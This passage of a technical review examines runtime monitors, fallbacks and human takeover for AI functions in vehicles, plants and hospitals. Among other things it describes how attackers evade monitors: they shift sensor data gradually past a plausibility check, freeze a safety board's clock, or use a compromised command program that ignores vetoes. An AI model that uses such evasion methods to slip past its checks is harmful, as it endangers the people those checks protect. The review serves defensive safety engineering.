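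After an injury, the operator alone shouldn't decide whether its fleet runs, because it loses money every day the fleet is idle. California's suspension took that decision away from Cruise. Two days later, the company paused all its driverless cars. It installed a software update in its human-supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they resumed driving. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

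That evidence is necessary, but it covers only one case. A reviewer would also want results for pedestrians in other positions, for wrong map labels, and for minor scrapes on fast roads, where staying still could be the wrong choice. The recall report describes a change only to the collision detection software, not to the tracking that lost the pedestrian or to the map. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the US road safety regulator had opened its investigation into the broader question of whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. The regulator closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise having ceased operations.

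If nobody finds the cause, the operator can replace every suspect part, or restart under conditions in which another failure would do little harm, such as at low speed with a supervisor on board. In a plant, the operators should also check what the controller will do in the first second after it restarts. If it reloads its last saved command, and that command was to close the cooling valve, the restart will repeat the failure.

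## Setting monitors and redundancy: undetected errors against needless stops

A fallback works only when something triggers it, and every monitor that can trigger one makes mistakes. If engineers set a monitor to stop the AI function at the slightest doubt, they turn wrong outputs into missing ones. That is safer for a reactor whose cooling valve springs open when the signal is lost, but on a shuttle, a sudden stop can injure standing passengers.

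Process engineers call a needless stop a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, quote one definition of the term as an unintended shutdown of the process. Even when the shutdown itself is safe, it adds some risk, because staff can make mistakes while resetting and restarting the plant.

### What each kind of monitor misses

| Monitor | How it works | What it misses | Typical needless stop |
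|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | Rejects values that physics rules out | Wrong values within the plausible range | A rare but real event |
| Comparison of sensors | Raises an alarm when two sensors disagree | Errors that affect both, as in fog | A slight misalignment |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Rejects inputs unlike the training data | Mistakes on ordinary inputs | A strange scene that the model handles correctly |
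| Confidence threshold | Rejects outputs with low scores | Confident mistakes, and people the detector never listed, who have no score at all | A correct but uncertain detection at dusk |
| Watchdog timer | Raises an alarm when an output is overdue | Wrong outputs that arrive on time | A short delay that does no harm |

A plausibility check works better if it uses the machine's recent history instead of a fixed range. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this with NASA engine data on a language model that orders maintenance for jet engines, relying on an estimate of how many cycles each engine has left. A fixed range of 0 to 125 cycles accepts an estimate of 80 for an engine that is about to fail. But an engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle each time the engine completes a cycle, so an engine with 10 cycles left yesterday can't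 have 80 today.

With the fixed range, an attacker with a single chance to alter the sensor data could make a failing engine look healthy in 15% of cases without setting off the monitor. The check against history reduced this to zero. It also cut the success rate of the opposite attack, making a healthy engine look worn out, from 53% to under 5%. But an attacker who shifted the estimates gradually still succeeded in 64% of cases, because each accepted estimate became part of the history for the next check. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest comparing new estimates with the last state that a person verified.

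Checks on timing depend on a clock, which can also fail. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated drones and a ground vehicle, each with a safety board that could veto any command, for example when its sensor readings were too old. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the board could no longer calculate the age of its data and grounded a vehicle with healthy sensors in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time instead, the last readings from dead sensors never appeared out of date, so the board kept using them in all ten runs. Checks on the content of the readings still worked, so an obstacle five metres away triggered a veto. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the board its own timer that an attacker can't reach through the vehicle's software.

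A veto also needs something independent to enforce it. In one version of the simulation, the program that issued the commands was also supposed to obey the vetoes. A compromised copy of that program ignored them and flew the drone into a building in all ten runs. When a separate gate stood between the program and the autopilot, the drone stopped in time in every run, but ten runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

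### Testing monitors by hazards prevented and outputs lost

Researchers often judge monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This is the wrong test for safety, because a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends testing the monitor inside the system it protects. In simulated driving, for example, researchers have run the same scenarios with and without a monitor, then counted the dangerous events it prevented and the unnecessary interventions it caused.

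Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, made a similar count for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test pictures under a strict standard for locating the runway. The researchers added three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and angle against the conditions the system was designed for. Another compared the picture's brightness, saturation and two similar statistics with those of the training pictures. The third compared values inside the network with those it had produced for correct detections.

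All figures below are percentages of the 2,212 pictures. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of pictures at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Picture statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
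| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of the pictures, and rejecting the same share at random would have caught almost as many. Among the pictures they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7% (10.5/59.2), compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Only the check on the network's internal values did clearly better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

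The results change when the pictures are degraded. In the heaviest artificial fog, the network made errors on 29.3% of pictures, and the check on picture statistics caught nearly all of them, but only by rejecting 95% of all pictures, most of which the network had handled correctly. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network's errors rose to 38.6%, and the same check caught only 6.0%, presumably because this blur barely changes the four statistics.

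Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in such conditions because the conditions are rare. That is reasonable for one aircraft whose pilot can take over, but less so for a fleet of driverless cars, because fog covers a whole city at once and would cause all the needless stops on the same morning. The test also treated every picture separately, whereas a real landing produces a sequence of pictures, which gives a monitor more information.

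### The arithmetic of voting

Engineers can also duplicate the function that detects danger and combine the results from the two channels. Suppose each channel independently misses a real danger with probability p = 0.001 and raises a false alarm with probability s = 0.001 per check. If either channel can stop the system, a danger goes undetected only when both miss it, with probability p², but the probability of a needless stop doubles to about 2s. If both channels must agree before the system stops, the probability of an undetected danger rises to about 2p and that of a needless stop falls to s².

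With three channels, engineers can require any two to agree before stopping the system. Any of the three pairs of channels could then miss the same danger, so the miss rate is about 3p². Similarly, the rate of needless stops is about 3s². Both kinds of mistake are therefore less common than with a single channel when p and s are small.

| Rule for stopping | Misses, if independent | Misses, if 10% are shared | Needless stops per check, if independent |
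|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Either of two | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Both of two | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 0.000001 |
| Two out of three | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |

The column for shared misses assumes that one miss in ten has a cause that affects every channel, such as glare. Each channel's miss rate of 0.001 then consists of 0.0001 that all channels share and 0.0009 of its own. When either of two channels can stop the system, the miss rate is:

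0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101

This is a hundred times worse than the figure for independent channels. Adding more channels of the same kind doesn't help, because the shared 0.0001 remains. For shared misses to matter no more than independent ones, they would have to be at most about 0.1% of the total. If 10% of false alarms are also shared, the two-out-of-three rule causes a needless stop about once in 10,000 checks instead of three times in a million.

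Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors for the petroleum industry on operational experience. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* adds a correction for each voting rule. The correction matters because a fault in only two of three channels is enough to defeat a two-out-of-three vote. If each pair of channels shared a different 10% of their misses, the miss rate would be about 0.0003 instead of 0.0001.

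### How often different AI models make the same mistake

Much of the evidence on shared mistakes between AI models comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the 71-model comparison, against 33% expected from random choice. In the 349-model comparison, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so a second model may become less useful as a check as both become more accurate.

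*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a lone correct answer loses a majority vote. A monitor that instead raised an alarm at any disagreement would catch most of the majority's mistakes, but it would also raise many false alarms on questions the majority had answered correctly.

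These agreement rates measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They are not beta factors, because they don't measure how often one model is wrong when the other is. If a system detects errors by comparing two models, an agreement rate of 60% means it misses 60% of the cases where both are wrong. The problem is worse for pedestrian detectors, because two detectors that both miss a person give the same output for that person, so comparing them never reveals the error.

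Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three forecasts have errors of equal size and correlation r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by:

√((1 + 2r)/3)

At r = 0.77 the average is only 8% more accurate than one forecast. At r = 0.2, it is 32% more accurate.

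The oldest evidence on shared mistakes comes from ordinary software. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every agent had received the same specification, so using a different model or programming language didn't remove the cause.

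Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed less than once. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed, though the researchers could identify them only because they had a reference program that gave the right answers.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs in a group, the share was below 30%.

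None of these experiments measured vision systems in vehicles, so the 10% in the voting table is still an assumption. But they give no reason to expect a shared fraction near 0.1%. They also strengthen the case for pairing a camera with a simple distance sensor instead of with a second network trained on similar pictures.

### From false alarms per check to stops per hour

A false alarm rate that looks small per check can still cause too many needless stops on the road. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm rate of s = 0.001 per check would stop the vehicle needlessly 36 times an hour. Limiting needless stops to one per 1,000 hours requires a rate of about one false alarm in 36 million checks.

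Even that may not be good enough for a fleet. If 1,000 vehicles each have one needless stop per 1,000 hours, the fleet averages one every hour. A fleet of 10,000 averages ten an hour, and if each stop takes a recovery crew half an hour, needless stops keep five crews constantly busy.

One remedy is to act only when an alarm lasts for several checks. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them from 36 an hour per vehicle to one every 28 hours, and requiring three would reduce them to one every 28,000 hours. But successive frames are similar, so a false alarm is likely to repeat. The shuttle can also tolerate a detector failure for only two frames, so its monitor can't wait for a third.

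### Setting a threshold from the harm of each mistake

Many monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide at what score the fallback begins. Let q be the probability that the output is dangerously wrong, H the harm if nobody stops the system when it is, and N the harm of a needless stop. Stopping is better when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × N, or:

q > N/(N + H)

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the system should stop whenever q is above about 0.1%. A monitor's score is rarely a reliable probability, so engineers can instead try several thresholds on recorded data and add up the harm from missed dangers and needless stops at each one.

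The invented figures below cover 10,000 hours of driving with one real danger. A needless stop counts as one unit of harm.

| Setting | Chance of missing the danger | Needless stops | Total harm if a miss counts as 1,000 | Total harm if a miss counts as 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 3,000 |
| Moderate | 10% | 100 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Insensitive | 40% | 10 | 410 | 40,010 |
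| No monitor | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If a miss counts as 1,000 units, the moderate setting is best and the very sensitive one does more harm than having no monitor. The very sensitive setting becomes the best choice if a miss counts as 100,000. Measurement cannot determine how many needless stops are as bad as one injured pedestrian, so whoever sets the threshold should record the ratio so that reviewers can dispute it. The ratio also varies by location, so a vehicle may need different thresholds for a motorway and a car park.

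Monitors that do more harm than good also turn up in experiments. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested monitors on simulated robot arms that sometimes failed to complete a task. An alarm stopped the arm and restarted the task, which saved time if the attempt was going to fail and wasted time if it wasn't. The researchers derived the highest false alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using. Put simply, it is:

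(failures ÷ successes) × (average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm)

For one robot, 13.7% of attempts failed, so there were 0.159 failures for every success. The monitor detected 88% of failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit, and each step counted as about 0.001 of a reset. The monitor therefore saved 0.88 × 87 × 0.00103 ≈ 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm counted as 1.24 resets, because the arm had to start again. The monitor would break even at a false alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.079/1.24 ≈ 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%.

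Even an ideal monitor that detected every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The usual measures of detection accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no real monitor lowered costs relative to never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. One monitor did lower costs slightly in some tests of deliberately weakened robots, including a robot that failed 34% of the time, because more frequent failures leave more costs to avoid.

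These limits are strict because a failure in the simulation only wasted time. If each failure had also caused damage worth one reset, and the alarm had come early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate in the example would rise to about 11% and the monitor would be worthwhile. But this monitor's alarms often came late, at step 133 of 220 on average. The researchers restarted the failed attempts from saved points. Even with a scripted recovery movement, only half of the attempts had any point from which the arm would probably have succeeded, and the last such point was typically at step 64.

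The same threshold can also produce more false alarms in use than in testing. The researchers set all their monitors for a 5% false alarm rate, but one reached 26.5% on new tasks. One of the settings in *ConfGuard* had the same target and rejected 14% of normal data. After each rejection, the monitor compared the next estimates with an increasingly outdated history, so one false alarm often led to several more. Arunkumar and colleagues reduced the rate to 3.4% by calibrating the monitor on complete engine histories, with each rejection affecting the next check as it would in use. For a 5% target, their method needs at least 19 such histories from normal operation, and the engines must resemble those the monitor will later protect.

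### Triggering the monitor on purpose

An attacker who can't make an AI system give wrong outputs may still be able to make its monitor reject correct ones. When Arunkumar and colleagues altered sensor data to do this, their monitor referred 96% of maintenance decisions to a person. The cost per decision rose from $6.90 to $43, all of it staff time that produced no useful maintenance. The safety board that grounded a healthy vehicle when its clock stopped had the same weakness.

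Arunkumar and colleagues point out that such an attack is easy to notice, unlike one that quietly changes decisions. Staff in a maintenance office would soon wonder why the system was referring nearly everything to them. On a road, noticing the attack may not help much, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance causes harm before anyone checks the alarm rate.

The alarm rate of a whole fleet can still reveal an attack. If needless stops were independent, a fleet that averages one an hour would have eight or more in an hour only about once in 11 years. Eight stops in an hour therefore almost certainly have a common cause, which could be an attack or something else, such as snow. Arunkumar and colleagues propose monitoring the fleet's alarm rate this way but haven't tested it.

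Deciding what to do next is harder. If the operator raises the threshold or switches the monitor off to keep the fleet moving, the attacker can then cause wrong outputs. A limit on the number of alarms per machine, which Arunkumar and colleagues also suggest, has the same problem if the system ignores alarms above the limit, because an attacker can use up the allowance first. Acting on every alarm with a less disruptive response is safer, for instance slowing the vehicle until a separate sensor confirms the danger. Asking people to decide can create a backlog, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. In the maintenance test, the monitor normally referred 8% of decisions to people, so the attack gave them about twelve times their usual number of cases.

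## Preparing the people who take over

When a monitor rejects an output, or no output arrives, the fallback is often a person, such as a driver, doctor or control-room operator. Engineers sometimes assume that this person will be ready, even though they would never install a backup computer without testing it. To take over, the person has to notice that the AI has failed, have enough time, understand the situation, have tools that still work, and have kept up their skills. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

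### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It matters most for silent failures, because the person is then the only monitor.

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong AI advice affected the diagnostic reasoning of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with the errors,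 and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a group. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion presumably made the same mistakes because the same cases mislead people and models. Overall, doctors did better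 with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it.

People catch gross errors more reliably. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed two drugs, then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion. But the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had already chosen their own doses, and they knew nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients.

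The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 1% of an AI's recommendations were unsafe and these rates held, physicians reviewing 1,000 recommendations would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. In practice, they would probably come to trust an AI that is right 99% of the time, so they would stop fewer safe recommendations but also miss more unsafe ones.

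Inexperienced people seem to be more vulnerable to AI errors. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of one remedy. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may work less well on a model's natural mistakes than on planted ones, because the other models may make the same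 mistake and give it a green light.

### Taking back control of a car

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself but may request that the driver take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

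One analysis they cite covers 520 average takeover times from earlier studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Apart from the longest, no average exceeded 8.7 seconds, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the same data. Reports from four manufacturers about real cars give a shorter mean of 1.14 seconds, possibly because test drivers were watching for trouble. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. In a study of non-urgent takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore warn against designing for the average, which would leave slower drivers without enough time.

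All of these times are too long for the shuttle, which has half a second to begin braking for a person 23 metres ahead. At 50 km/h it would reach that person in 1.66 seconds, about a second before the average driver in the 520 results would have touched the controls. Even a driver who matched the fastest average, 0.69 seconds, would hit the person at about 20 km/h. Practice can't make people fast enough, because they need time to see a hazard and move a foot. Remote staff, who have a queue of questions to answer, are even slower. When the tolerance time is under a second, an automatic fallback has to act first, and a person can take over only once the vehicle is stable or has stopped.

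A car can give its driver more time by requesting a takeover earlier. At 110 km/h, ten seconds' notice means making the request 306 metres before the point where the driver must act, so the car has to detect that far ahead that it can't handle the situation. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map, but if its detector misses a pedestrian without flagging an error, nothing triggers a request. Liang and colleagues found that results improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when they have far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

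Touching the controls is also only the start of taking over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of drivers supervising assistance systems on ordinary roads. They measured safety by time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives four seconds.

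In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A closing gap keeps shrinking until someone brakes hard enough, so these figures don't prove that the drivers made things worse. But the danger often peaks after the system has handed over control, so automatic emergency braking should stay active during those seconds.

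These drivers were also better prepared than someone reading or watching a film would be. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the assistance switched off.

### Skill after months of AI assistance

Drivers who rarely drive, or doctors who rarely search for disease without help, may get worse at these tasks. The best-known evidence of this deskilling in medicine comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

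In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

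The study was observational and used existing records, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

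The second group of patients also included more men, who have adenomas more often, but was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But the records didn't include the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the adjustment can't rule out a change in which patients were sent for examination.

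The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. A trial of the same product had found that it raised detection by about a fifth, so if patients and working conditions had stayed the same, we would expect a rate of about 34%. Changes in the patients or the workload may have lowered detection both with and without the AI, or doctors may have searched less carefully even with it on. Chance could also explain the gap between 28.4% and 25.3%.

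Later studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
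|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But in a Japanese study, Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and detection without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. Three years of extra experience could have hidden a small loss, though.

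The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. The Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the AI was introduced as before. If the Polish loss was real, it may have affected mainly the smaller growths.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven, and Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as hypothesis-generating. None of the three studies tested the worst case, in which a doctor who has used AI for every examination for five years suddenly loses it. The Polish and Japanese doctors regularly worked without AI, and the Norwegian doctors had time to readjust. A doctor in the worst case might do worse than any of them.

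### Hospital care when the computers are down

Doctors can make little use of their skill if they can't see the patient's records. Most of the evidence on working without computers comes from failures of ordinary hospital systems, not AI.

*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned shutdown of a hospital's main information system, which did not involve AI. The system was off for about 90 minutes from 2 am, when the hospital had 1,936 inpatients. Staff had two substitute programs, one for looking up records and one for emergency prescriptions. The lookup program had 260 users. Staff issued 22 prescriptions, including orders for tests, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to carry out.

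That delay is acceptable for a routine blood test but not for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. The conditions were also about as easy as possible, because staff knew the date in advance and needed only one prescription every four minutes. The substitutes worked on a quiet night, but an unexpected failure on a Monday morning would be a much harder test.

Real failures can be larger and longer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined, 239 directly supported patient care. A hospital that plans to send patients to its neighbour may find that the neighbour has the same problem. *What are the implications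 for patient safety and experience* describes a laboratory system failure in England in 2016 that affected two large hospitals for three weeks. Both were affected because one did the other's laboratory work.

### Procedures, staffing and drills

Few of the measures that experts recommend have been through a trial.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light beside AI advice | One randomised trial, on written cases |
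| Training in the limits of AI | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice; the trial had no untrained group |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Used in the intensive care simulation, but not compared with the reverse order |
| Takeover requests timed to suit the driver | Proposed by Liang and colleagues, who call for more research |
| Substitute programs for records and prescriptions | One planned shutdown at night |
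| Regular practice with the AI off | Advice only |
| Separate records of performance with and without AI | Advice only |
| Spare staff for simultaneous failures | Advice only |

A manual procedure has to fit within the tolerance time, and adding up its steps is a quick way to check. Suppose the AI controller of the chemical reactor closes the cooling valve, and the tolerance time is ten minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, and an operator takes two minutes to reach the screen, three to find the cause and two to open the valve by hand. The cooling then needs three minutes to take effect. The total is 11 minutes, which is one minute too long. If the procedure has operators open the valve before they look for the cause, the total falls to eight minutes.

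Staffing plans need the same arithmetic. Suppose the patient-alert software from the earlier example watches 200 patients in a hospital that has dropped its hourly checks. If the software fails, nurses have to resume those checks. At five minutes per patient, that is 1,000 minutes of work every hour, or about 17 nurses who do nothing else. A hospital that can't provide that many nurses should decide in advance which patients to check first.

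The nurses also need to know when the software has stopped. Its screen should show when it last checked each patient and change visibly if that check is too old. A watchdog timer outside the program should sound an alarm if the program stops.

Drills can show whether these preparations work together. In a later letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended scheduled periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulation. A useful drill measures how long people take to notice the failure, take over and bring the system to a safe state. Some drills should come without warning and at busy times, provided a supervisor can restore the AI at once. Drills for cars or reactors are safer in a simulator.

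Practising with the AI switched off prepares people only for missing outputs. To prepare for wrong ones, they need to practise on cases with plausible errors, mixed with enough correct outputs that they can't succeed by rejecting everything. Trainers should use recorded or invented cases, since planting errors in live care would endanger patients.

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs data on about 820 colonoscopies without AI from before its introduction and another 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before the AI arrived, so at that pace one doctor would need about five years to do 820. Hospitals would have to pool results from many doctors, which can reveal a general decline but not which doctor needs more practice.

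## Testing the system and judging the evidence

Drills test the people who take over, but the monitors and fallbacks need tests too. Real failures are too rare and varied to wait for, so engineers cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. They make the AI's outputs wrong, late or missing while the whole system runs in a closed loop, meaning that the vehicle or plant reacts and its reaction changes what the sensors measure next. Then they check the results against the hazard list. For the shuttle, they would record its speed on impact and its distance from the nearest person, as well as the detector's accuracy.

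The hazard list also helps testers choose which faults to inject. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) used STPA to find situations in which a wrong command from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, would be unsafe. Injecting faults in those situations produced more hazards and reduced the number of combinations to test.

Testers can inject a fault at its source, such as by flipping a bit in memory, or at the output, such as by deleting a person from the detector's list. Injecting it at the source also tests the monitors that should catch that kind of fault, while changing the output tests how everything after the detector handles a missed person, whatever caused the miss. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recorded a learned driving agent's actions on an empty road and replayed them on a road with obstacles, as if the agent had missed every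 one. All the designs compared faced the same mistake, so any difference in the outcome came from the safety mechanisms.

### Six faults at one junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected faults between the perception and control software of a simulated car. The car had to cross a one-way street where five other vehicles had right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. Its control software looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach the junction in the middle of that gap.

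The researchers completed 8,695 normal runs and 9,661 with fault injection. They gave each fault a probability between 1% and 50%. In half of the test conditions, the software randomly set whether the fault was present in every cycle (about 14.5 milliseconds). In the other half, it did this only once, at the start of the run. The published odds imply that about 1.3% of normal runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.9% of runs with fault injection.

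| Fault | What the software did | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removed one crossing car | 5.2 |
| Blind region | Removed all cars in a strip 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | Rotated all positions by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| Phantom | Added a car that didn't exist | 2.2 |
| Latency | Delayed the information by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | Changed all distances to the junction by up to 100% | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

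The effects behind these averages varied widely. The 0.29-second delay had no significant effect, but the 0.58-second delay tripled the odds of a collision, so the deadline at this junction probably lies between the two. A 25° rotation to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. Faults involving the third car in the queue reduced the odds to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and the traffic, and another junction could reverse them.

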